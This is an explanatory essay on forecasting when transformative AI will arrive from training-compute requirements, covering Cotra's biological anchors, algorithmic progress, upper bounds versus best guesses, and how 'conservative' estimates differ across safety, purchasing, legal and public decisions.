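# Choosing between conservative and central estimates of the computing power transformative AI will need

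## What is being forecast, and the two kinds of estimate

Compute-based forecasting is a method of estimating when artificial intelligence will transform the world. A forecaster estimates how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, then works out when some developer will be able to pay for it. Such a system is usually called transformative AI, meaning AI capable enough to change civilisation, but authors set different thresholds. Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), requires AI that can automate essentially all the human work behind scientific and technological advance. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), accepts any of several markers, such as AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress or made half of all people permanently unemployable.

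Forecasts of this kind spread their probability over many dates, and a planner has to choose one to act on. Two planners who accept the same forecast can therefore make very different plans. For example, two directors of AI safety research programmes might both accept a forecast that gives an even chance that developers can afford enough computation within five years, and a one-in-ten chance that they can within about fourteen months. One director plans for five years and spends her budget on doctoral students, who will finish about when she expects to need them. The other plans for fourteen months. No student who starts now will finish by then, so he hires people who already know the field to work on whatever safeguards they can have ready next year.

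### Two lines that cross

Developers make a modern AI model by training it, which Karnofsky describes as a massive amount of trial and error. The model makes a guess, receives the right answer and adjusts its internal wiring, millions of times over. Each arithmetic operation in this process counts as one FLOP, and training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. (FLOP/s measures hardware speed.) The totals are so large that forecasters talk in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. The research institute Epoch AI, in its list of key findings (2026), puts the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, a 5 with 26 zeros after it.

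The compute requirement is the amount of training compute that would suffice for transformative AI. Nobody has trained such a system, so the figure has to come from indirect argument. Ajeya Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, puts most weight on a family of estimates that multiply three quantities:

training FLOP = F × H × (K · P^α)

F is the computation the model performs per second of its own experience. H is the number of those seconds that must pass before anyone can tell whether a change to the model helped or hurt it. The term in brackets is the number of such trials the model needs, which grows with P, the number of adjustable parameters it has. K and α are scaling constants. Most of the uncertainty comes from H. Cotra found every value from one second to several years plausible, and because the formula multiplies its terms, that range alone spreads the answer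 over about eight orders of magnitude.

The amount of compute required also depends on the methods available in a given year. Cotra's estimate assumes the algorithms of 2020, and she notes that the same exercise for a later year would put more probability on small amounts of compute. Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, which reduces the compute needed for a given result. This is known as algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures it both as the fall in compute needed for a fixed capability and as the gain in capability from a fixed compute budget.

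How fast the requirement falls is uncertain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. Anson Ho, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), guesses about tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval from twofold to fiftyfold, and admits that his answer might change from day to day. He lacks good data because outsiders often do not know how much compute went into a model, and the tests that measure capability go out of date too quickly to show a long trend.

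Meanwhile, the compute that developers can afford is increasing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Most of this growth comes from higher spending. Training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, while the performance that a dollar buys in AI chips has risen about 1.5-fold a year since 2023. Multiplying the two rates gives roughly the observed fivefold growth.

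Transformative AI is forecast to arrive when the rising supply of computing power meets the falling requirement. Karnofsky expresses both in dollars. When he wrote, training a model ten times the size of a human brain on the hardest human tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than the world's wealth. But that cost falls as hardware and software improve, while the amount AI companies can spend on one model rises, perhaps to a trillion dollars or more.

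Some authors redraw this chart with only one moving line. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, holds the requirement at the methods of a fixed year and counts better methods as extra compute. It defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute, so one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. Both versions of the chart give the same date. If physical compute grows fivefold a year while the requirement halves, the gap shrinks tenfold a year. The same happens if the requirement stays fixed while effective compute grows tenfold. Comparing a falling requirement with rising effective compute is a mistake because it counts every improvement in method twice.

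Drawing two separate lines may also wrongly suggest that they have separate causes. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 88 per cent of its extrapolated efficiency gains, on a logarithmic scale, to two changes: the switch from LSTMs, an older design of language model, to transformers, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes improve efficiency more at larger scale. In one comparison that Ho reproduces, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM was 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. If that pattern holds, developers who stop buying bigger computers will also lose much of their algorithmic progress, and both lines will flatten together. The evidence is thin, though. The experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP but the conclusions extend to 10^23, and Ho suspects that better data accounts for a good part of the gains.

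### The middle and the edges

Nobody knows how much computing power transformative AI will require, so careful forecasters state the requirement as a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every range of possible values. A quantile is the value below which a given share of the probability lies. For example, there is a 10 per cent chance that the requirement is below the 10th percentile. The median, or 50th percentile, is the usual central estimate, and the requirement is equally likely to be above or below it. An interval is the range between two quantiles. The common 80 per cent interval runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th, which leaves a 20 per cent chance that the requirement lies outside it.

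Ord shows how much uncertainty a single-number forecast can leave out. He uses the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, a leading figure among those who expect AI early. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI systems will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He thinks 2028 is the most likely year, but gives only a 27 per cent chance that such systems will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord warns that if people are told "4 years", almost all of them will hear "between 3 and 5 years".

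An upper bound is a number that the true value is supposed not to exceed. If the argument for a hard upper bound is sound, the probability that the true value exceeds it is zero. A soft upper bound leaves a small probability of that, so it is a high quantile with no stated percentage. For example, Epoch AI's visual summary of Cotra's report (2022) suggests that the date when training one enormous model becomes affordable could serve as a "soft upper bound" on when transformative AI arrives by any route, because training such a model is a brute-force way to get there.

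A bound is a single number, just as a point estimate is, though people often describe the planner's choice between them as if only the point estimate were. The director who plans for fourteen months has committed to one figure as firmly as his colleague who plans for five years. The only difference is that his figure comes from an edge of the distribution and hers from the middle. The planner can also choose between two edges. A low estimate of the computing requirement implies early arrival, and a high estimate implies late arrival. Karnofsky uses "conservative" for late forecasts, but the word would suit early ones just as well for anyone who fears being unprepared.

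The same reader can use one forecast for both purposes. Karnofsky first recommended Cotra's method as the best available way to make a "best guess estimate" of when transformative AI will arrive. He then wrote a follow-up for sceptics titled *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. They are round, they make the arithmetic easy, and they are nobody's forecast.

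Let the requirement, at today's methods, have a median of 10^32 FLOP. Let its logarithm follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3 orders of magnitude. Let effective compute, with hardware, spending and better methods rolled together, stand at 10^27 FLOP today and grow tenfold a year. If the true requirement is R, the lines cross after

years = (log10 R − 27) / g

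where g is the growth of effective compute in orders of magnitude per year, so that tenfold growth means g = 1. On a bell curve the 10th and 90th percentiles lie 1.28 standard deviations either side of the median, which comes to about 3.8 orders of magnitude.

| Point in the distribution | Requirement (FLOP) | Years to crossing at 10× a year | Years to crossing at 3.6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 10^28.2 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
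| Median | 10^32 | 5.0 | 9.0 |
| 90th percentile | 10^35.8 | 8.8 | 15.9 |

The two directors were reading this forecast (1.2 years is about fourteen months). It has no hard bound, because a bell curve leaves a little probability above any figure. The median is a better central estimate here than the average, because a few extremely large possibilities raise the average of the FLOP figures themselves to about 10^42.4, which is higher than 99.97 per cent of the distribution.

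The starting point of 10^27 is about twice Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4. Tenfold annual growth also has some support, since *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts growth in effective compute from pretraining, the main phase of training, at more than tenfold a year. But tenfold could be too slow. Combining Ho's tenfold figure for better software with fivefold growth in physical compute would give fiftyfold growth a year, and the median crossing would then come in 2.9 years instead of five.

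The right-hand column of the table uses a growth rate that forecasters actually assumed. Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold a year, while the measured rate was 10.7-fold. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, the part of the model Cotra said she had spent the least time on. When the analyst John Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. In the invented example, the same change in growth rate shifts the median crossing by about four years and nearly halves the width of the 80 per cent interval, without any new information about the requirement.

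An upper bound on compute therefore gives an upper bound on the date only when combined with a lower bound on the growth rate. The example uses a fixed growth rate, so its interval is too narrow. According to Alexander, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the same criticism of Cotra's model. He thought it was overconfident because it used single values for quantities that needed distributions, such as the speed of algorithmic progress.

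About 5 per cent of the example's bell curve lies below 10^27 FLOP, which implies a 5 per cent chance that developers already have all the compute they need, even though they have not built transformative AI. Either the requirement is not that low and the curve needs trimming, or the compute is sufficient and something else is missing. Karnofsky says a developer must also hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest of all, find a way to give the model a huge number of tries at the task that matters. The crossing date is therefore when compute stops being the obstacle, and transformative AI may arrive later.

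Cotra trimmed the low end of her distribution. She reasoned that if a training run the size of AlphaStar's (a game-playing system that used about 10^23 FLOP) were enough, some company would probably have already trained a transformative model, or at least one with a massive economic impact. She set the probability below 10^23 FLOP to roughly zero, applied a discount that shrank between 10^23 and 10^27, and applied none above that. The invented curve in the table is not trimmed. Removing the part below 10^27 and scaling up the rest would move the median only to 10^32.2 FLOP, but it would move the 10th percentile from 10^28.2 to 10^28.8. The director who plans on the median would gain about two months, and her colleague who plans on the 10th percentile would gain nearly eight.

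## Deciding which error the plan must guard against

A careful planner cannot simply ask for the conservative estimate, because it can be high or low depending on which error someone wants to avoid. A scientist who distrusts bold claims worries about wrongly announcing that transformative AI is near, so her conservative estimate is a high compute requirement and a late date. For someone responsible for preparing, the conservative estimate is a low requirement and an early date, because he worries that the technology will arrive before the safeguards are ready.

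An upper bound on compute reassures only the scientist. Suppose we treat the 90th percentile of the invented forecast, which is crossed in 8.8 years, as a soft upper bound. The scientist can then say "within nine years" with little fear that the requirement will prove too high for her claim. The person preparing learns only that his deadline is probably no later than that. He would need a lower bound to rule out the one-in-ten chance of a crossing within about fourteen months.

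Cotra's 2020 forecast uses "conservative" in the scientist's sense. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports that her conservative version has a median of 2090 and gives transformative AI a 2 per cent chance of arriving by 2036, while her best guess has a median of 2050 and gives it an 18 per cent chance. Her aggressive version gives it 45 per cent. A safety funder who picked the conservative version because it sounded prudent would be planning for a chance of arrival by 2036 that is one-ninth of Cotra's best guess.

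### Puerto Rico, 2015

In *The Precipice* (2020), his book on threats to humanity's long-term survival, Ord describes a conference he attended in Puerto Rico on 3–5 January 2015, which a Future of Humanity Institute notice (2015) lists as *The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges*. He writes that everyone there agreed that uncertainty about timelines called for "conservative assumptions" about progress, but half meant that plans should allow for disappointingly slow science, while the other half meant that plans should allow for the danger arriving unpleasantly soon. Ord gives no count, so "half" is presumably his impression.

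He compares this with the first conversations between the physicists Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi about an atomic bomb. Szilard recalled that Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume the bomb would happen and take every precaution. Two people could hold these positions and still agree on the bomb's probability.

Ord thinks much of the tension over AI risk comes from this difference. When he wrote, people who played down the risk said that human-level AI was probably decades away and that regulating research immediately would be a mistake. People who urged caution mostly agreed on both points. The two groups disagreed about whether a threat that looked decades away deserved attention now. They no longer agree about the dates (Kokotajlo's median is 2030), so more of today's disagreement is about the forecast itself.

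Two years after the Puerto Rico conference, attendees at an expanded conference at Asilomar in California agreed on a set of principles for AI research. One of them, "Capability Caution", is to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what future AI can do, because there is no consensus. This is Szilard's kind of caution, since it means not relying on AI staying weak but doesn't require anyone to claim that AI will become powerful.

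### Karnofsky and his reader

Karnofsky ran into the same ambiguity when he published his 2021 essay on Cotra's method. He suspected that her dates were too late but kept his own close to hers, partly because he preferred to "err on the conservative side". This surprised a reader who half-remembered Ord's story about Puerto Rico. The reader thought short timelines were the conservative assumption because they leave less time to prepare.

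Karnofsky replied that he would use "conservative" the reader's way in some contexts, but he thought it was often reasonable to associate conservatism with reluctance to depart from conventional wisdom and the status quo. In his view, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to make an issue a higher priority. He thought this worked better, and made for clearer communication, than asking people to justify ignoring a new issue.

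Karnofsky did not think the burden of proof was impossible to meet. In a companion essay, he grants that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but says that transformative AI within a few decades is a less extraordinary claim than it sounds. In his reply to the reader, "priority" means attention and money, so he was applying a standard of proof to what people do as well as to what they say.

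### Conservative predictions and conservative decisions

In *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* (2023), Rob Bensinger argues that a decision is conservative only if it avoids gambling the future on AI having modest effects, even though a forecast of modest effects may sound conservative.

He borrows an illustration that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, published in 2001. When a company builds a toll bridge, the conservative assumption for revenue is that half as many drivers as expected will pay, while the conservative assumption for engineering is that ten times as many will cross, most of them in fifteen-ton trucks. The accountant and the engineer can use the same traffic forecast, but the accountant plans for the low end to avoid bankruptcy and the engineer plans for the high end to keep the bridge from collapsing.

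Bensinger would rather not call the modest forecasts conservative, because that confuses sounding normal with being robust to uncertainty. He also worries about people who see their job as prediction only, because they leave out extreme possibilities that sound too strange and so push the whole discussion towards riskier choices.

As evidence, Bensinger cites a 2022 survey in which 48 per cent of machine-learning researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance that advanced AI's long-run effect would be extremely bad, for example human extinction. He saw far less concern than that in how the field behaved. He changed his wording after a reader pointed out that only 738 of about 4,271 researchers had responded, and that worried people may have been more likely to respond. The survey still shows that many researchers hold such views, but it cannot show that half the field does.

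Another reader objected to the bridge comparison. Engineers have plenty of traffic data and can calculate the worst case, which is heavy trucks bumper to bumper in every lane, but nobody can do the same for a machine that hasn't been designed. This is a good objection to "assume the worst" as a rule for compute. The worst case for someone preparing is that developers already own nearly enough computing power, and a plan for that case would have to be finished today. The planner has to choose some small probability to guard against, and how small depends on how much harm each error would do.

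Bensinger is also probably not asking for conservatism. He conceded in the comments that real conservatism would mean hedging against one-in-a-thousand risks, as bridge builders do. He wanted people who already believe in a one-in-ten risk to act on that belief. This makes his argument easier to accept, because it requires people to be consistent but not to adopt a special principle of caution.

One commenter proposed that, in both uses, being conservative means giving due weight to the worst case, which is looking stupid for a pundit and millions of deaths for a policymaker. The commenter then illustrated this with made-up numbers, assuming a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a pundit's words affect only his reputation, raising the alarm scores −4.4 and staying calm scores +0.8. Raising the alarm scores lower because he will probably look foolish in five years, and being proved right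 would be worth little to him if the catastrophe killed everyone.

Now suppose the words do have an effect. An alarm raises the chance of a serious response from 2 to 2.5 per cent, and such a response gives humanity a 20 per cent chance of surviving a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. The alarm then adds

0.10 × 0.005 × 0.20 = 0.0001

to the probability of survival. With about eight billion people alive, that comes to 800,000 lives in expectation, and the pundit's embarrassment hardly matters. The commenter mentions the danger of crying wolf but thinks it is probably a secondary consideration. That seems too quick. The entire benefit comes from half a percentage point of extra response, and a false alarm that reduced the response to a later, equally likely danger by the same amount would cancel it.

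Another reply questioned whether Bensinger had described his opponents correctly. This reader thought that many researchers doubt abstract arguments are much evidence without more direct data. They may write "10 per cent" on a survey form, but they don't seriously consider extinction a possible outcome. The reader contrasted them with officials early in the COVID pandemic, who said that evidence for masks was lacking and did not suggest wearing them anyway. Those officials presumably knew that masks might help, so it is fair to criticise their decision. Researchers who never gave extinction a real probability need better evidence before any advice about decisions will persuade them.

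### What the burden of proof protects

Karnofsky's rule has a sensible purpose, because anyone can describe a frightening possibility but people can investigate only a few. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) observes that people who study existential risks tend to worry most about the risks that are hardest to analyse. He thinks it can be reasonable to assume roughly a 10 per cent chance of disaster when first hearing of such a risk. But that estimate partly reflects how little anyone knows, and a planner who fully funded work on every such risk would soon run out of money.

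*On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates* argues that Yudkowsky has made dramatic and seemingly overconfident predictions at each stage of his career, so his estimates deserve no more weight than those of other established researchers. Whether or not that is right, someone who warns too early can also expect listeners to discount the next warning.

A commenter on *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* disputes that a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI is enough to justify the effort spent on it. The commenter argues that AI safety could do more harm than good if it takes resources from nuclear disarmament or from improving international relations.

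These are strong reasons to demand evidence before asserting that transformative AI will arrive early, but weaker reasons to delay preparing for it. A speaker with thin evidence can usually keep quiet or give a probability, then say more next year. A research director has no such neutral option. If she puts off hiring until somebody proves that AI is near, she has already bet on a late date, and the proof may come when too little time is left to do the work.

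*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* argues that even a 1 per cent chance, within a decade, of a technology that humanity might not survive is enough to warrant urgent investigation and some precautions. The essay leaves open what form the response should take, and some burden of proof is reasonable there. Someone asking for a large budget should have to show that the money would do more good on AI than on disarmament. That comparison can favour AI even if no one has proved that the early date is right.

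People can prepare for transformative AI to arrive by a certain date without claiming that it will. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalls a private talk in 2018 by about two people close to Open Philanthropy, who wanted to take short timelines seriously but demanded confidentiality. They feared that others would conclude that AI was worth getting into without concluding that it was dangerous. Outsiders cannot check this account, which is one person's memory of a confidential event. If it is accurate, anyone planning from public statements would have missed the speakers' concern about an early date.

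In the post that prompted this recollection, Yudkowsky (2025) makes a broader accusation. He believes that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruism movement held badly mistaken timelines and that those beliefs controlled funding, though he published this so that others could try to refute it. The post does not establish that reluctance to sound alarming caused the mistake. Even so, funders should check whether they are using a date because it is defensible in public or because it suits the decision.

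### Four decisions

An organisation may need different estimates for different purposes. An AI company could reasonably give its safety team a low estimate of the compute required and its bank a high one, provided it told both that the estimates came from the same forecast.

A cautious planner has the clearest reason to assume a high figure when buying compute. A company that buys chips to train a transformative model loses money if the requirement turns out higher than it assumed, since the chips may be too few and will age while it waits. A legislator who uses training compute to decide which models a law covers has more reason to worry about a low requirement, because a dangerous model might then fall below the threshold.

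A speaker, unlike the others, can say "one chance in ten within fourteen months" and let her listeners choose a planning figure. The last column of the table gives the cautious assumption for someone who must settle on one side. The entries are judgements about typical cases, and unusual circumstances could reverse them.

| Decision | Error if the requirement is lower than assumed and AI comes early | Error if the requirement is higher than assumed and AI comes late | Cautious assumption |
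|---|---|---|---|
| Starting safety work | Safeguards are not ready. Everyone bears the harm, which may be irreversible. | Work starts too soon and some of it goes out of date. Funders, researchers and neglected causes bear the cost. Partly reversible: staff can move and some knowledge lasts. | Low requirement, early date |
| Buying compute to train the model | The company holds back and a rival gets there first. Its owners bear the loss. Partly reversible: it can still buy or rent, but later. | The chips are too few, or lose value before they earn anything. Owners and lenders bear the loss. Resale recovers only part of it. | High requirement, late date |
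| Setting a legal threshold | The threshold is too high and a dangerous model escapes the rules. The public bears the harm. Legislators can lower the threshold but cannot undo the harm. | The threshold is too low and the rules cover harmless models. Developers and regulators bear the cost. Reversible by amendment, though perhaps slowly. | Low requirement, and so a low threshold |
| Making a public claim | The speaker has reassured people wrongly. Listeners bear the harm. She can correct the claim but cannot return the lost time. | The speaker has raised a false alarm. She and others who give warnings lose credibility, which is slow to rebuild. | High requirement, late date for a flat assertion; a stated probability reduces both errors |

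## Telling best guesses from bounds in published compute estimates

Some published compute estimates are the author's best guess at how much compute transformative AI will need. Others are upper bounds, meaning amounts the author thinks would be enough, even if a better method could need far less. A planner who mistakes an upper bound for a best guess will expect transformative AI too late.

### How fast the brain computes

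The oldest estimates concern the speed of the human brain. In its report on a method called the Direct Approach, Epoch AI traces the use of biology to anchor AI forecasts back to I. J. Good in 1966 and names Hans Moravec's 1998 work as a notable later example.

Moravec, a roboticist, began with the retina, because programs for robot vision already did some of the same work. He judged that matching a retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The whole brain is roughly 100,000 times bigger, so his best guess for the brain was about 10^14 instructions per second.

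In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Ray Kurzweil found estimates of 10^14 to 10^15 calculations per second for the human brain but used 10^16, which he considered more conservative. The higher figure is cautious because it means machines will take longer to match the brain. His figure is therefore a best guess with a margin added.

Joe Carlsmith reviewed the evidence for Open Philanthropy in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Alexander's essay *Biological Anchors* (2022) gives Carlsmith's range as 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Multiplying the brain's roughly 10^15 synapses by about one signal per second each, and about one FLOP per signal, gives the middle of that range. Carlsmith himself estimated how much computing power would suffice. He thought 10^15 FLOP per second was more likely than not enough to match the brain's abilities, and gave less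 than a 10 per cent chance that it would take more than 10^21. The second figure is a soft upper bound with a stated probability, which too few bounds have.

All of these figures are speeds for running a brain-like system. The compute requirement is a total number of operations, and it is much harder to meet. Alexander mentions a Japanese supercomputer that could already perform 10^17 FLOP per second, the top of Carlsmith's range. A training run of 10^30 FLOP would take that machine about 300,000 years.

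### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra's 2020 report, usually known as Biological Anchors, estimates training compute from brain speed in six ways. She calls each one an anchor and weights it by how plausible she finds it. All the figures assume 2020 methods.

| Anchor | What sets the total | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10^28 | 5% |
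| Neural network, short horizon | Brain-like model, trials of 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain-like speed, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | Brain-like model, trials of 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Brain-like model, trials of 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
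| Evolution | All computation in animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor allows | not estimated | 10% |

The lifetime anchor starts from a brain that performs 10^15 FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or 10^24 FLOP in total. Cotra doubted that a machine could learn with so little compute. By her count, OpenAI had trained its language model GPT-3 on about 100 human lifetimes of reading, and AlphaStar had needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience to play one video game. She multiplied the total by 1,000, a factor she describes as somewhat arbitrary, to get a median of 10^27 FLOP. The median rose to about 10^28 when she excluded amounts of compute that companies could already afford.

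For the evolution anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^16 seconds of evolution by 10^25 FLOP per second, the combined computation of all the animals alive at any one time. She got the second figure by assuming 10^21 animals and treating the average ancestor as a nematode, a tiny worm that performs perhaps 10,000 FLOP per second. She thought engineers could beat natural selection fairly easily, for instance by using smaller populations, but she left the median at 10^41 FLOP as "an easy fudge" to make up for computation she might have missed.

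The genome anchor assumes that evolution searched through compact genomes that build large brains, and that researchers might do something similar. A human genome holds about 750 million bytes, far fewer than the number of synapses in a brain, so a model built this way would need much less training data. Cotra was sceptical because the same reasoning implied that around $2.25 million would be enough to train a model that learns new games about as well as a person, and nobody had succeeded despite various attempts.

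### One anchor, step by step

Cotra put most weight on the three neural-network anchors, and among those, the most on the medium-horizon anchor. That anchor uses the training formula from the opening section, and its central figures are as follows.

1. The brain performs about 10^15 FLOP per second.
2. The model performs 10^16, because human designs may be ten times less efficient.
3. Dividing by about 30 gives 3 × 10^14 parameters. Existing networks perform 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input, and a model working at human speed would process between one input every ten seconds and ten inputs a second. Cotra picked a ratio within the resulting range of 0.1 to 1,000.
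4. The model needs about 10^14 trials. Cotra used distributions for the constants in this step, so 10^14 is worked backwards from her median. Alexander's summary of the formula implies the same number.
5. Each trial lasts 8.8 hours, or about 3.2 × 10^4 seconds of the model's experience.

Multiplying the speed, the length of a trial and the number of trials gives

10^16 × 3.2 × 10^4 × 10^14 ≈ 3 × 10^34 FLOP

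An error in the estimate of the brain's speed almost doubles, in orders of magnitude, in the estimate of training compute. A faster model also has more parameters, and Cotra assumed that the number of trials grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8. A tenfold error in speed therefore becomes a 63-fold error in training compute, and Carlsmith's range of four orders of magnitude becomes about seven.

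The exponent of 0.8 was probably too low. After nostalgebraist (2022) linked to DeepMind's paper *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Jacob Hilton replied that the number of training examples now appeared to grow in direct proportion to the number of parameters, which means an exponent of 1. For a model 100,000 times larger than those then in use, this change would raise Cotra's estimate tenfold.

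The length of a trial is still the largest uncertainty. It depends on how much of the training must go to skills that take years to play out rather than seconds. Cotra tried a simple rule in which a share q of the training goes to the fastest skills, the same share of what is left goes to the next fastest, and so on. The average trial lasts 15 minutes if q is 0.8 and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Uncertainty about q is enough to move the estimate from the short-horizon anchor to the long-horizon one, whose medians differ by about seven orders of magnitude.

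### A best guess with bounds inside it

Each anchor is a wide probability distribution, and Cotra took their weighted average. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* gives the spread of the result as more than 20 orders of magnitude. The three lowest anchors hold 35 per cent of the weight, and half of the medium-horizon anchor's 30 per cent brings the total to 50. If the overlapping tails cancel out, the overall median is therefore roughly that anchor's own median of 3 × 10^34. Alexander found that using only this anchor barely changes the model's dates.

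The overall median is a best guess, but some of the estimates behind it are not. Cotra describes the long-horizon anchor as a "naive default" that errs on the conservative side because it assumes researchers will find no shortcut for teaching slow skills. She gave an 80 per cent chance that this anchor or one requiring less compute would prove right.

Karnofsky, in *Replies to Ancient Tweets* (2022), calls the evolution anchor a particularly conservative soft upper bound, but Cotra's numbers imply at least a 15 per cent chance that the anchor's median, 10^41 FLOP, would not be enough with 2020 methods. She put 10 per cent of her probability beyond all the anchors, and thought 25 per cent would be defensible. Half of the evolution anchor's weight also lies above its median.

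The report's basic scenario, training a single giant model, can serve as a soft upper bound on the computing power needed, but according to Alexander, Cotra also saw reasons to regard it as a lower bound and settled on treating it as a central estimate. Karnofsky notes the report's own caveat that its forecast is likely to be too aggressive for the first few years and too conservative more than 50 years out. Someone who needs an early planning date and someone who needs a late one would therefore have to correct it in opposite directions.

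To turn compute requirements into dates, Cotra had to estimate what developers could afford. At the 2020 price of about 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the medium-horizon anchor's median would have cost around $300 quadrillion. According to Epoch AI's summary, her main assumptions were that the price of compute would halve every 2.5 years until it had fallen by a factor of a million, and that better methods would halve the compute required every two to three years, up to a limit that depended on the anchor. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to 1 per cent of the largest economy's GDP.

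Cotra's calculation gave a 10 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 per cent by 2052 and almost 80 per cent by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. She also assumed that transformative AI will not arrive this century if the computing power it requires exceeds the evolution anchor, which she called somewhat conservative. This assumption capped the probability by 2100 at 90 per cent, however fast computers improved.

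Alexander tested the dates by changing several inputs at once. He reweighted the anchors, cut the maximum spending tenfold, lowered economic growth, slowed the fall in hardware prices and sped up algorithmic progress. The median moved only from 2052 to about 2065. This small shift is weak evidence that the dates are robust, because his changes partly cancelled. Faster algorithms bring the date forward, while lower spending and slower hardware progress push it back. In his 2026 retrospective, he showed that a large error in one growth rate was enough to make the dates wrong.

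### The conservative analysis

Cotra also published a version with deliberately pessimistic inputs. Karnofsky describes it in a reply to the forecaster Matthew Barnett, who had objected that the main forecast gives transformative AI such a high probability this century only because it assumes decades of fast progress in hardware and algorithms. In the conservative version, the compute a dollar buys doubles every 3.5 years and levels off at 10,000 times its starting level, and several other inputs are also more pessimistic. The weighted average still gives a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2100, and only the evolution anchor gives less.

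The conservative forecast's lower ceiling on hardware improvement matters more than its slower doubling. At one doubling every 3.5 years, it takes about 47 years to reach its ceiling of four orders of magnitude, while the main forecast takes about 50 years to reach its ceiling of six. Hardware therefore stops improving around 2070 in both, but a dollar ends up buying a hundred times less computation in the conservative one.

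This is not an upper bound on the date, because half of the probability lies after 2100. It is a median, calculated from inputs that lean towards late arrival. (The report on red teaming Karnofsky's timelines gave this version a median of 2090. Both figures can be right if Karnofsky was rounding, since a median of 2090 leaves slightly more than half the probability before 2100.)

Karnofsky thinks the inputs are too pessimistic when taken together. He expects developers to put more effort into software and specialised chips if hardware improves slowly, so it would be a mistake to assume slower hardware progress without adjusting the other inputs. That expectation is reasonable, but the extra effort may not bring more progress if, as *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests, better methods depend on bigger training runs.

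### An upper bound from scaling laws

Epoch AI developed the Direct Approach in 2023 partly out of dissatisfaction with Cotra's anchors model, which it criticized for having many free variables and leaving a very broad range of answers. The Direct Approach starts from scaling laws rather than the brain. These laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict how a model's error falls as training compute grows.

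A language model predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Some of its prediction error can never be removed, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The rest measures how far the model's text differs from human text. Epoch AI converts this remaining error into the amount of text an ideal judge would have to read to tell the model's writing from a person's.

Suppose the avoidable error is d per token, measured with natural logarithms. Each token then gives the judge d units of evidence on average. Moving from even odds to nine to one takes ln 9, or about 2.2 units, so

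tokens needed = 2.2 / d

If d is 0.01, the judge needs about 220 tokens, which is a long paragraph. If the model has to pass for a scientist over 10,000 tokens, roughly the length of a research paper, d must fall to 0.00022. The forecaster then uses the scaling law to find how much compute would bring the error down that far.

Epoch AI presents the estimate as an upper bound because a model whose papers nobody can distinguish from a scientist's could presumably do the scientist's work, but a model with detectable quirks might also be able to do it. The estimate is an upper bound only if the scaling law holds far beyond the runs it was fitted to and if producing the text amounts to doing the work.

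The forecaster must also choose the length of the text. In DeepMind's 2022 scaling law, the avoidable error is roughly proportional to compute to the power −0.15, so requiring a text ten times longer multiplies the compute needed by several million. The Direct Approach has fewer inputs than Biological Anchors, but much of the uncertainty that Cotra put into the length of a trial is now in the length of the text.

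Because the inputs are uncertain, the output is a probability distribution for the upper bound, which is easy to misread as a distribution for the compute requirement itself. If the argument is sound, the requirement is never higher than the bound. The median bound therefore has at least an even chance of being enough compute, and perhaps a much better chance, but it would be too high as a central estimate of the requirement.

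### Models without a single threshold

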